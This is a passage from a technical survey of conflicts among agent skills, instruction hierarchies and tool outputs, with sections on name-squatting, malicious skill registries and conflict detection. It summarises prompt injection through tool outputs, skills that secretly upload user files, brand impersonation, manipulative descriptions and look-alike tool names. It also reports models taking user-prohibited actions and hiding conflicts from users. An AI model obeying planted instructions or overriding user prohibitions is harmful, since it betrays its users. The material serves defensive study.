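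It seems best to treat a skill as having no authority except what a person gives it, limited to the skill's intended job and to that person's own authority. OpenAI treats tool outputs similarly. When a user asks a coding agent to build a feature, she implicitly delegates authority to the project's AGENTS.md, README and relevant code comments. The model should ignore instructions in these files that are clearly unrelated to the task, and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. OpenAI also considers an AGENTS.md in the current folder probably more trustworthy than a stray text file among the user's downloads.

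The user delegates about as clearly as she can when she names `acme-web-deploy`. Her own `deploy` then doesn't apply to this task, even if its text is still in the context. If she adds "but skip staging", that specific instruction limits what she has delegated. If she asks the agent to use `acme-web-deploy` and also change the database, she may have forgotten that the skill prohibits this. This case fits well with OpenAI's guidance that the model should ask for confirmation before a potentially damaging action when the user may have made a mistake.

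The request to push is still hard to resolve. In a personal project, the agent should probably push, because the user explicitly asked it to. In a company, the answer depends on whether "Never push" is a convention the user may set aside or a policy she has to follow, and the agent can't tell which from an ordinary SKILL.md.

### Conflicts between two ranks

Ranks matter only if models follow them, and early results were discouraging. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on conflicting system and user instructions. The models responded more to social cues inside a single user message, such as "CEO requires", than to the formal difference between system and user messages.

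Stronger models now do much better on simple conflicts like these. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some, the user asks for something that breaks a rule in the system prompt, such as saying a banned word. In the others, the user sets an ordinary task and the conflicting instruction is hidden in a tool's output, such as a repository's README or a support ticket.

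On average, the models kept to the system prompt's rule in 84.6% of the first kind and resisted the tool's instruction in 69.6% of the second. These averages weight the types of rule equally. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4, so the best models had nearly solved the benchmark. The models succeeded on about 97% of 365 control tasks without a conflict, so their failures were probably not due to the tasks being too hard.

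The kind of rule also mattered. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool, the models protected confidential information in 80.3% of cases but kept to the required answer format in only 49.8%. For example, they would refuse to leak another customer's ticket but would switch language if a web page contained an instruction to do so. Skills consist largely of rules about format and procedure, so a model's resistance to dangerous orders is a poor guide to whether it will keep the user's chosen format.

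Clearer wording helped models resist conflicting instructions. On a matched set of direct conflicts, average compliance with the system prompt's rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A detailed warning about tool outputs raised resistance to instructions in those outputs from 63.4% to 76.2%. For Grok 4.20, resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%.

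Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction in the tool conflicts, including those in the README, but this does not show that it would handle skills correctly. A model that ignored everything arriving through a tool would also get a perfect score, yet it would ignore every skill it read from disk. An agent has to tell a README's legitimate build instructions from an order that someone has slipped in among them, and both arrive through the same channel. McCauley and colleagues tested only whether models reject unauthorised instructions, not whether they also follow the authorised ones in the same file.

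### Conflicts among many ranks

A coding agent can face far more than two sources at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore label each instruction with a privilege number and tell the model that the lower number wins. Their benchmark, from April 2026, has 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. In 427 of the tasks, the model writes a short Python program and is given 12 instructions about style, such as whether to indent with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. On average, six of the 12 should win. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions to prompts from 46 real agents.

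The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. Several models also took McCauley and colleagues' test of two ranks, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | System over user | User over tool | Many ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 32.7% |

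Part of the gap comes from the scoring. In the benchmark with many ranks, a program passes only if it works and satisfies every winning instruction. If a model handles each of six winning instructions correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, it passes with probability q⁶. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks at high reasoning effort, which corresponds to a q of about 92%. The agent would therefore keep any single rule far more often than the headline score suggests, though that score is the relevant one for a user who needs every rule to hold.

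Models still have difficulty with the ranks themselves. Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions. Accuracy was 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points lower, depending on the model, in the version with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts than in the version with 6 ranks and no conflicts. The 12-rank version also contains more instructions, so its length may account for some of the drop.

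The wording of the ranks also affected the results. Replacing the ordinal labels with scores, where the higher number wins, lowered accuracy on the coding tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Opus 4.6, even though the same instructions should have won. When the researchers shifted the scores by up to three without changing their order, at least 8% of the results flipped between pass and fail on five of six models. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of those flips.

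GPT-5.4's coding score rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% with high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 all date from February or March 2026, and their makers have since released stronger models, so the 42.7% result from spring 2026 may understate what current models can do.

### Role, label and position

A system prompt comes before the user's message, has a different message type and usually reads like a policy, so any of these could explain why a model obeys it. To separate these explanations, Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only its delivery. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote 1,080 scenarios, which the researchers then reviewed. Each scenario contains instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as five different ways to capitalise a field name. The instructions came from an operator's policy, a repository's configuration,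 the user, a tool result and a saved note. Programs scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

In most of these models, putting a policy in the system message did little to stop a conflicting instruction in a later message from overriding it. Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6 to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42%. Only OpenAI's two gpt-oss models usually followed it, at 63% and 76%. OpenAI had trained them to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above the user's. Their figures leave out replies that followed neither instruction. With those replies included, the two models followed the policy 35% and 51% of the time.

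When the task was to call a tool or write a file, putting a policy in the system message seemed to make it less likely to win. A policy placed first in the real system message won 6 to 49 points less often than the same labelled text placed first in a user message. This held for every model, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The cause is uncertain because all three model families' chat formats put tool descriptions beside the system message's text. The loss did not appear in output-format tasks, which involve no task tools, and on gpt-oss the system role helped in those tasks by 11 to 14 points.

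This weakens the case for designing a harness that ranks skills by channel. Moving a team's skill into the system prompt raises its formal rank, but on many open models it may not make the agent follow the skill more often, and for actions with tools it could make the agent follow it less often. The study covers no models from Anthropic or Google and none of OpenAI's hosted models, and most of its instructions are a single line, so designers would have to test their own agents.

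Explicit labels worked better than message types. When each line had a priority number, Qwen3.5-122B followed the stated order in 76% of replies without step-by-step reasoning and 95% with it, excluding replies that followed none of the instructions. When those replies were counted as failures, no model reached 95%, even with only two priority levels.

### A user's memory against a skill

Some conflicts are between sources that no one has ranked. Many agents store facts and preferences from earlier sessions as memories and add them to the context. A memory might contain the address a user has always deployed to, while a skill gives a new one. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, argues that neither source outranks the other. Both usually arrive in the same part of the context, and separate teams build the two systems without agreeing on an order. A fixed order would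 also work badly, because the agent could never adapt to its user if skills always won, and an old habit could override a security update if memory always won.

Pandey wrote 52 such conflicts over facts, output format, procedure and permission. Each was run three times under each of three conditions on three open models, for 1,383 completed runs. In a permission conflict, one source requires an action that the other prohibits, such as migrating a database without the user's approval. The table shows how often the skill won, first with no stated order of precedence and then with a line at the top of the context giving skills "absolute and total precedence".

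| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

Without a stated order of priority, which instruction won depended on the model and the subject of the conflict. The two Llama models tended to follow the user's memory on format and the skill on actions, though the smaller model split almost evenly on procedure. When the conflict was about permission, Llama-3.3-70B nearly always took the action the user had prohibited, while GPT-OSS-20B usually declined.

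Putting the skill closer to the request raised its share of wins by 6 to 28 points on facts and procedure for all three models. On format, it made no difference for GPT-OSS-20B and lowered the skill's share for the Llama models.

The last cell of the table shows the most worrying change. Adding one sentence about skills and memory, with no mention of safety, raised the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B took a prohibited action from 28% to 90%. An engineer might add such a line to settle conflicts over server addresses and, without realising it, remove the user's own safeguards. Ranking a whole source affects all its rules, whether trivial or dangerous, so a narrower line, such as one limited to addresses and formats, would be safer. The models are small or old by current standards, and Pandey wrote all the scenarios alone, so the exact rates matter less than the size of this shift.

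The models rarely mentioned the conflicts. In Pandey's tests, 98.8% of the runs in which an agent called a tool contained no text besides the call, and 89% of all runs gave the user no sign of the contradiction. The first figure probably overstates how often a real agent would say nothing, because real agents usually write a reply after their tools have finished. But Laddha and colleagues found that when models obeyed one of two conflicting instructions, they flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies.

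### Two skills of equal rank

A hierarchy settles a conflict only if the two instructions have different ranks. Two skills in the same project folder, written by members of the same team and loaded the same way, have the same rank by channel and by installer. If both are only advice, they rank equally on that measure too. The `conventional-commits` and `ticket-first-commits` skills, which set conflicting rules for the first line of a commit message, are tied in this way.

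Adding levels doesn't resolve a conflict between two skills unless someone assigns them different levels. Zhang and colleagues assume that the harness or the application's developer has already assigned the levels, and suggest deriving them from facts such as the sender's role or a file's location. Two neighbouring skills share all of those facts, so they would get the same level. The benchmark doesn't test this case, because its conflicting instructions always have different levels.

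Both Zhang and colleagues and OpenAI break ties in favour of the later instruction. This is sensible for one person's messages, because a user who writes "use tabs" and then "use spaces" has changed her mind. The order of two skills reflects only which file the agent happened to open first, not a change of mind, so the tie-break lets load order decide the conflict even though load order gives neither author more authority.

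Models don't reliably apply that tie-break. When Laddha and colleagues put an operator's policy and a repository's configuration in the same system message, the second won only 11 to 36% of the time. When instructions were in separate messages, the later one often won. The same model could therefore give opposite results depending on whether the harness joins two skills into one message or sends them separately.

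When rank doesn't settle a conflict, the content of the rules sometimes can. Pandey proposes that when one source prohibits an irreversible action and another requires it, the prohibition is the safer default, since the agent can still take the action later. OpenAI's default to inaction when root rules conflict follows similar reasoning. Under this approach, an agent told both "never push" and "push afterwards" would wait. The approach doesn't help when the rules disagree about whether the first line of a commit message needs "feat:" or a ticket number. Both are equally safe, so someone on the team has to pick one.

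## Name-squatting: packages published to capture a name

Most collisions between packages are accidents, but a name-squatter publishes a package under a name chosen to capture requests or installations meant for something else. The target can be a popular skill, a company's brand, or a nonexistent skill whose name a model made up.

A harness can't distinguish a squatter from an author who picked the same name by chance, so it applies the same precedence rule to both. They differ in purpose, and a shared name alone is weak evidence of that. Investigators have to infer the purpose from other signs, such as copied text, a false claim to represent a company, or behaviour that the description leaves out.

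Squatting takes four forms, each of which relies on a different mistake:

| Form | What the publisher does | The mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied name | Uses the name of a known package, tool or brand | The user, model or harness takes the copy for the original |
| Near-miss spelling | Uses a name a character or two away from a known one | The user mistypes or misreads the name |
| Invented name | Registers a name that models tend to make up | The model recommends a skill that its developers never saw and nobody had published |
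| Winning description | Writes a description that attracts the model | The model picks this skill from the catalog over one that suits the user better |

In the last form, a package captures requests through its description, and its name can be accurate. This stretches the definition of name-squatting, but it belongs here because a model chooses skills mainly by their descriptions, so a description can work just as a name does. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which classifies threats to skills, compares such a description to an inflated rating in a shop.

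Two earlier attacks worked in similar ways. In 2018 security researchers showed that an attacker could publish a skill for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, under a name that Alexa would hear when a user asked for a different skill. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan described dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a stranger's public package because it has the same name as a company's private one.

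### Copied names and impersonated brands

The best evidence that people already do this with skills comes from a January 2026 survey of two public registries. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that triggered an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

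A single actor had published 85 of the 157, or 54.1%. Each impersonated a different brand, and the brands spanned 15 industries. The actor adapted the visible parts to the brand and filled in the rest from a template, so all 85 skills had 26 lines in common. A user looking for a company's official skill may install the impostor even if the company has never published a skill.

Another skill in the survey was a copy of a legitimate one for making presentations. The texts were 98.3% similar, but the copy had three extra lines, which made the agent run a script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A user would not have noticed the upload from the slides alone.

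The survey probably missed some malicious skills, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and some harmful code runs only after a longer delay or a particular trigger. Liu and colleagues looked for harmful behaviour, not squatted names, so their figures don't show how common squatting is. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

*SkillSieve* (2026) reports another audit, which found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, with 335 of them from one campaign. This is a much higher share of malicious skills than in the previous audit, but the two shares aren't comparable because the studies used different collections and methods. Since one publisher was behind most of the cases in both audits, a registry could remove much of the problem by comparing new skills with each other to find shared templates.

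### Same-named tools on MCP servers

Copying names also works with MCP servers, because each server's author names its tools. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe how an attacker could imitate either a server or a tool. A server called `mcp-github` might pass for the legitimate `github-mcp`, and a tool called `send_email` might receive messages the user meant to send through her usual email service. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) also describes malicious tools that closely imitate legitimate ones and receive their requests.

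A registry that examines one server at a time can't detect that two servers offer tools with the same name. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classes this as a merge error, since each server's tool list is valid alone and the conflict appears only when a harness combines the lists. If two equally trusted servers both offer `delete_file`, the harness has no good basis for deciding which one the user meant. If one of them is less trusted, the user almost certainly meant the other, and a harness that tracks trust could choose correctly without asking.

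*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends identifying a tool by its server as well as its name, so that an outside server can't take over the harness's own `read_file`. This helps only if the harness still uses the server's name when it runs the tool, which Cursor did not do when Li and Gao tested it.

A server's owner can also capture a name after the user has approved the tool, by keeping the name and changing the definition behind it. MCP doesn't require a new approval for this change. The same work therefore recommends that the harness store a fingerprint of the approved definition and ask the user again if the definition changes. Package managers similarly record a fingerprint of each library they install.

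### Names that models invent

Many developers ask an agent to recommend a skill instead of searching a registry. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured how often the recommended skill doesn't exist. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations (four models on their own and eight agents). They took 5,000 prompts from developer forums, where the right answer might be that no such skill exists, and built the other 10,000 from descriptions of popular published skills, so that a correct skill always existed. They counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the registries or in a SKILL.md file on GitHub.

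On average, the models invented 36.0% of the names they gave, and the agents invented 36.9%. The rates ranged from 6.5% to 62.0% and were higher for forum questions (43.1%) than for prompts with a known answer (29.4%).

These percentages are the share of distinct skill names that were invented, so they don't give a user's chance of receiving a bad recommendation. Yuan and colleagues counted each name once, however often it came up, and left out prompts for which the system named no skill. Claude Code named no skill for 90.9% of the prompts. For the rest, it produced 234 distinct names and invented 81 of them, a rate of 34.6%.

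The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile. Yuan and colleagues report 5,669 distinct invented names and say that 92.8% of them came from only one configuration. But their counts for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338, far more than those two figures allow. If the smaller total comes from a stricter check, the headline rates are too high.

Most of the invented names are reasonable guesses. A model may name a package after what it does, as in `text-editor-tool`, or after a familiar product, as in `visual-studio-code`. A web search doesn't correct the mistake, because it returns many pages about text editors, which seem to confirm the name. Part of the problem is that most of the tested models finished training before Anthropic published the skill standard in December 2025. But Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, still invented 36.7% of its names without a search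 tool. The study doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

An invented name is useful to a squatter only if a model gives it again. The researchers ran 500 of the prompts ten times on each of seven configurations and counted how often the most frequent invented name for each prompt appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, and in all ten runs for 53% of cases. Open-weight models gave theirs in only 1.5 to 2 runs. Different models sometimes invented the same name, and in one case six did.

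Someone who had registered the 500 most frequent names would have captured 57% of the invented recommendations in this experiment. A real squatter would probably capture less, because the researchers ranked the names on the same prompts they used to measure coverage, and other users would ask different questions. The researchers also tested the attack by publishing a harmless skill under one recurring name and repeating the original prompt. Claude Code recommended the name again, and when they told it to install the skill, it found and installed theirs.

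Agents can also get the name of a real skill wrong. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that installs skills from a registry called ClawHub. Each skill on ClawHub has a display name for people and a separate identifier for software, and the two can differ. The researchers asked the assistant to install 14 real skills by display name, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose an identifier that nobody had registered. This rate is not typical of the registry, because the researchers picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause trouble. But if a stranger registered one of those identifiers, a user who named the right skill could receive the stranger's skill instead.

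### Why spelling filters and self-checks fail

Registries often defend against near-miss spellings by measuring edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. A filter typically flags a new name one or two edits away from a known one. Yuan and colleagues compared the invented names with 22,805 real ones and found a median distance of six edits. Only 9.3% were close enough to look like misspellings. The filter still works against typing mistakes, but invented names are usually new phrases rather than misspellings.

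Asking the model to check itself doesn't help much either. When asked whether named skills existed, seven models answered "no" to almost everything. They rejected about 91% of the names they had invented but recognised only 10% of the real skills, for an average of 51%, about the same as random guessing. When models reviewed their recommendations and removed doubtful ones, the share of invented skills fell from 40.8% to 33.2%, mostly because the models recommended fewer skills.

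Supplying real names worked far better. For each of 2,000 prompts, the researchers retrieved the ten published skills closest to the request and told the model to recommend only from that list. The average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The effect on usefulness varied:

| Model | Invented names | Correct skill named, when one existed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 12.9% |
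| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% → 10.0% | 2.2% → 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% → 0.9% | 16.5% → 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% → 0.6% | 20.7% → 16.0% |

Yuan and colleagues write that retrieval "crippled the agent's usefulness", but their figures only partly support this. The two stronger models lost about five to seven points, but the two weaker ones gained more than that, and the average rose from about 10% to 14%. The main drawback is that even with retrieval, no model found the right skill more than about one time in six. A developer who gets a wrong or empty answer five times out of six may well go back to guessing names.

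The researchers also tried accepting a name only if two models gave it independently. That removed 92.8% of the invented names, but also more than half of the real ones.

### Descriptions that win the choice

Once a squatter's skill is in the catalog, a few words in its description can lead a model to choose it. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, took 100 skills from ClawHub and made four variants of each by adding one favourable sentence to the description. They changed nothing else, so every variant did the same job as the original. For each task, an agent had to choose between the original and one variant. The study ran 2,000 trials on each of four models, with five tasks per skill.

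The agent picked the variant in 77.6% of trials on average, when it would have picked it about half the time if the extra sentence made no difference. All four models preferred the variants. Part of the effect may come from the longer description rather than the claim in it, because the main comparison didn't include a neutral extra sentence. The two skills were also otherwise identical, so the model had little else to go on, but a squatter who copies an existing skill creates almost the same choice.

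Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* that a skill's description can attract requests without telling the model to choose the skill. Across eight models, their method raised the share of requests that went to the target skill from 15.2% to 63.5%. Human reviewers blocked the material in only 2.9% of their judgements, compared with 91.4% when it openly told the model which skill to use. This attack is harder to carry out than the one Saha and colleagues tested, because the user must also reuse a prompt the attacker has published. Still, the result suggests that human review of skill descriptions can't be the only safeguard.

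### How quiet precedence raises the stakes

A captured name does more damage if the harness settles name conflicts without telling the user. Suppose the developer asks her agent to find a deployment skill, and it installs a squatter's package called `deploy` in her personal folder. Her team already has a `deploy` skill in the repository. In Claude Code the personal copy takes precedence, so the team's skill disappears from the catalog, and the agent no longer gets its staging step or its ban on changing the database. The harness shows no error because it has applied its rule correctly.

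The squatter's copy can still put the application online as the user expected, whereas a broken package would have made her look more closely. If she does check which skill ran, she finds the name she had in mind. A squatter's package can displace the skills that Anthropic ships with Claude Code in the same way.

Project-first precedence would have protected the team's skill here, but it lets an untrusted repository capture the name instead. Codex lists both copies. The model might still open the wrong one, but the developer has a chance to notice the second entry called `deploy`.

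### What the defences stop and miss

A registry can include the publisher in a package's name, so that `acme/deploy` and `stranger/deploy` are different packages. This prevents a stranger from publishing as `acme/deploy`, but it doesn't help if the user says only "deploy" and the agent fills in the publisher. GitHub names repositories this way, and when Spira and colleagues asked models for ten recently popular repositories by short name, the models gave the wrong owner 92% of the time. Packages with different full names can also collide after installation. Claude Code compares folder names, so two publishers' skills conflict if both are installed in folders called `deploy`.

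Spira and colleagues suggest platforms could instead forbid two owners from using the same repository name. That would stop strangers from reusing a known name, but it would also block honest authors, who often choose the same name for the same job. It would reward whoever registered a name first, including a squatter. Keeping the publisher in the name and making the agent look it up seems better.

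Searching reduces mistakes. In one of Spira and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash, running in the terminal version of Cursor, searched in 99% of runs when the user told it to copy a repository, and it got the repository wrong in 12%. When the user asked it only to print the copy command, it searched in 2% of runs and was wrong in 98%. The requests differed, so searching may not explain the whole gap.

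However, a lookup that checks only whether a name exists stops working once a squatter has registered the name. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend an authenticated index with verified entries, and an agent that refuses any name it can't match to an actual SKILL.md. These measures don't cover the software packages a skill uses. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, some published skills contained commands for packages that didn't exist, and attackers later registered those packages, so a user could choose a genuine skill and still run a squatter's code.

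Registries can also reserve names before squatters take them. This works best for names that many models invent repeatedly, and the registry's owner can redirect such a name to the skill the user probably wanted. But reserving the 500 most frequent names in Yuan and colleagues' repeated runs would have covered only 57% of the invented recommendations. The registry would also have to update its list as new models invent new names.

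GitHub and ClawHub disagree about whose problem this is. When Spira and colleagues reported their results, GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and not a vulnerability in its service. ClawHub accepted that invented names are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving high-risk names, checking new names more strictly and requiring a lookup before installation. It also pointed out that a squatter's skill must still pass its security scans.

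Trust checks on cloned repositories hold back a stranger's project skills, but they do not affect skills the user installs in her personal folder. They are also weak when the agent has fetched the wrong repository, because the user believes it is the one she asked for and has good reason to trust it.

Anthropic reserves certain names for its own Claude Code plugin marketplaces, the lists from which users install plugins, and blocks obvious imitations. This protects against impersonation of Anthropic, but not of a hosting company or the developer's team. Claude Code also refuses some characters and normalises names, converting different encodings of a character to one standard form before comparing names. This can catch a name written in the wide letters used in East Asian text, for example.

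Standard normalisation does not catch every look-alike. Some Cyrillic and Latin letters look the same on screen, but normalisation keeps them separate because they are different letters. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP, lists such substitutions among the ways to imitate a trusted tool. Software that compares names exactly would treat a `deploy` with one Cyrillic letter as a new name, so the imitation wouldn't hide the team's skill. The developer would see two entries in the menu that look identical.

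## Detecting and repairing conflicts

A check for conflicts can run when someone installs a package, when a session starts, when the model first opens a skill, or while it writes its answer. Early checks leave more time to fix a problem, but later ones can take the user's request into account.

### Comparing skills at installation

An installer can compare a new skill's name with the names already in use. This takes almost no computation and finds every exact match, as long as the installer compares the same names as the harness. It would have missed 147 of the 228 pairs of same-job skills by different authors that Yan and colleagues tested, because the two skills in each of those pairs had different names.

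Comparing the full texts also finds renamed copies. *SkillOps* (2026), a system for maintaining skill libraries, computes a fingerprint of each skill's body and treats skills with the same fingerprint as duplicates. It keeps the more useful copy and needs almost no calls to a language model. However, changing a single word changes the fingerprint. A looser test divides the number of short text fragments that two skills share by the number found in either. At a threshold of 0.8, this test found near-duplicates for 11.5% of the 216,938 skills in the *SkillCenter* (2026) library. Tests like this catch copies and light edits, but not two commit skills written independently.

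Comparing the meaning of descriptions could help with those. An encoder is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, and it gives similar descriptions similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Of Yan and colleagues' pairs from different projects that scored below 0.9, only 10 to 37% did the same job, depending on the score, so a warning for every such pair would usually be wrong. But a threshold of 0.9 would miss many real conflicts. To keep at least 95% of the same-job pairs in a calibration set, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.72 for skills from different projects and 0.52 for skills in the same project.

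The right threshold also depends on the encoder. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, seven encoders tested on the *SkillCenter* library flagged between 49% and 93% of skills as near-duplicates. Its developers read some of the high-scoring pairs and found different skills on related topics. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent that merges a new skill with an existing one whenever their similarity reaches 0.8. The risk of wrongly merging distinct skills is smaller there because each library starts empty and serves a single task, but the same rule could do serious damage to skills from different authors.

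Similarity therefore works as a quick first filter, but something else has to read the bodies. Yan and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for this. They first asked it whether a request meant for one skill could go to the other, judging by names and descriptions alone. It then read both bodies and classed the pair as doing the same job, near-duplicates, related but different, or unrelated. When it judged 200 pairs a second time, it gave almost the same verdicts. It also agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other. Both checks measure agreement, so they don't show what share of conflicts such a judge would miss.

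### Labelling individual rules

Two skills can do the same job without contradicting each other, so repairing a conflict requires identifying which rules clash. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that splits skills into single rules, labels the relations between them and writes one merged skill. A language model gives each rule a type, such as format or tool use, and a scope, which states when the rule applies.

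One of their examples has two spreadsheet skills. The first recommends openpyxl, an add-on library for Excel files, for editing formulas and formatting. The second requires workbook audits to use only Python's standard library, which doesn't include openpyxl. The rules apply at different stages of the work, so an agent can follow both. If the program doesn't keep a record of which stage each rule applies to, the rules look contradictory.

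The table keeps the openpyxl rule and varies the second rule to show all four labels. All the variants except the audit rule are invented.

| Second rule | Label | What SkillFusion does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use only the standard library for all work on spreadsheets | Hard conflict: the agent can't obey both | Writes a condition for when each applies, or states which has priority |
| Avoid add-on libraries where possible | Soft conflict: the rules compete without excluding each other | Writes one rule that respects both, then checks it against each |
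| Edit formulas with openpyxl | Redundant | Keeps the more specific rule |
| Audit workbooks with only the standard library | Compatible | Keeps both |

Comparing every rule with every other is expensive. The researchers' five spreadsheet skills contained 160 rules, which made 9,488 pairs across skills. A strict filter keeps only pairs with the same type and overlapping scopes. The final version adds back pairs that the filter may have dropped by mistake, for example because a scope was unclear. The researchers compared these versions on 300 pairs of rules, of which people had marked 60 as incompatible:

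| Pairs the model examined | Conflicts found, of 60 | False alarms, of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same type and overlapping scope | 36 | 5 |
| The same, plus doubtful pairs | 50 | 9 |
| All pairs | 55 | 24 |

The final version missed one conflict in six, and about one in seven of its warnings was false. In practice, a larger share of warnings could be false, because conflicts are much rarer in real skills than in this sample. Of the 9,488 spreadsheet pairs, SkillFusion labelled 190 as soft conflicts and three as hard conflicts.

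### Audits at the start of a session

A check at installation can't cover a repository that the developer hasn't cloned yet. Once a session starts, the harness has found every skill that shares a name with another. Yan and colleagues suggest that it warn the user then if a personal skill hides a project skill. Such a warning needs no language model, and it would be wrong about the names only if the harness had made a mistake. Nobody has tested whether it would change what users do.

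In Claude Code, a developer can run `/context` to list what is in the context window, including skills and instruction files. Anthropic recommends starting there when Claude ignores an instruction, because usually the file didn't load, came from an unexpected place, or was overridden by another file. The command helps only someone who already suspects a problem and knows which skill should be on the list.

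In version 2.1.283 and later, `/doctor prompt-audit` has Claude check the user's and project's instruction files, rules and skills for contradictions, outdated instructions and references to missing files. Claude then proposes edits but changes nothing until the user tells it to. Anthropic publishes no error rates for the audit, and its list of the files covered by default doesn't include plugin skills.

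In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) audited an older Claude Code system prompt by dividing it into 56 blocks, labelling each by topic and by whether it required, prohibited or advised something, and comparing blocks on the same topic. The audit found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions, in which a general instruction to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool clashed with a ban on the tool in the instructions for commits and pull requests. Another 13 were overlaps, where the prompt repeated a rule in slightly different words. Those could become contradictions if someone edited one copy but not the others.

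Mason concludes that a program could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model. But the program would need labels like the ones a person assigned by hand, so that figure isn't the success rate of an automatic audit. In a second test, ten language models read the system prompts of three coding agents and noted anything interesting. The test cost about $0.27 and produced 152 findings, but Mason acknowledged in an October 2026 correction that nobody had recorded a verdict on each one, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

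The number of contradictions an audit finds is a poor measure of risk, because even a correct finding may have little effect. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, looked for contradictions inside single skills, such as documentation that names two versions of the same library. They confirmed 1,182 in 575 skills, and about two-thirds of the skills had at least one. They then built 49 tasks around such contradictions and compared the original skill with a corrected one. The correction raised the average score by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and only 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three models read the faulty skill in nearly every run, but DeepSeek usually recovered from the error. Contradictions between two skills may have different effects, because either instruction can be right by itself and the agent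 gets no error message when it picks the wrong one.

Often the easiest way to repair a conflict is to delete one of the instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests in the company's own sessions that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. But those evaluations may not show whether the agent still follows a team's conventions, so before cutting its own files as heavily, a team should check them for rules it cares about.

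### A guard at the first read

When the model is about to open a skill, the harness has both the request and the model's choice, and the agent has usually changed no files yet. Yan and colleagues intervene at this point with a hook that runs before each tool call. If the model tries to read the rival skill first, the hook denies the call and returns an instruction to use the installed skill, without mentioning any of that skill's rules. The hook keeps blocking the rival once the installed skill is in use.

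In the main experiment, the model opened the rival skill first in 187 of the 936 combinations of skill pair and model. The researchers tested the guard on these 187, running each with and without it and repeating 148 of them, for 670 runs in total. The guard denied the first attempt to open the rival in 179 runs, and in 96% of these the model switched to the installed skill. Fulfilment of the core functions that only the installed skill specifies rose by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 12.1). This average includes many runs in which the model never tried to open the rival first. When the model tried to open the rival first both with and without the guard, the gain was 17.8 points. Task completion didn't fall.

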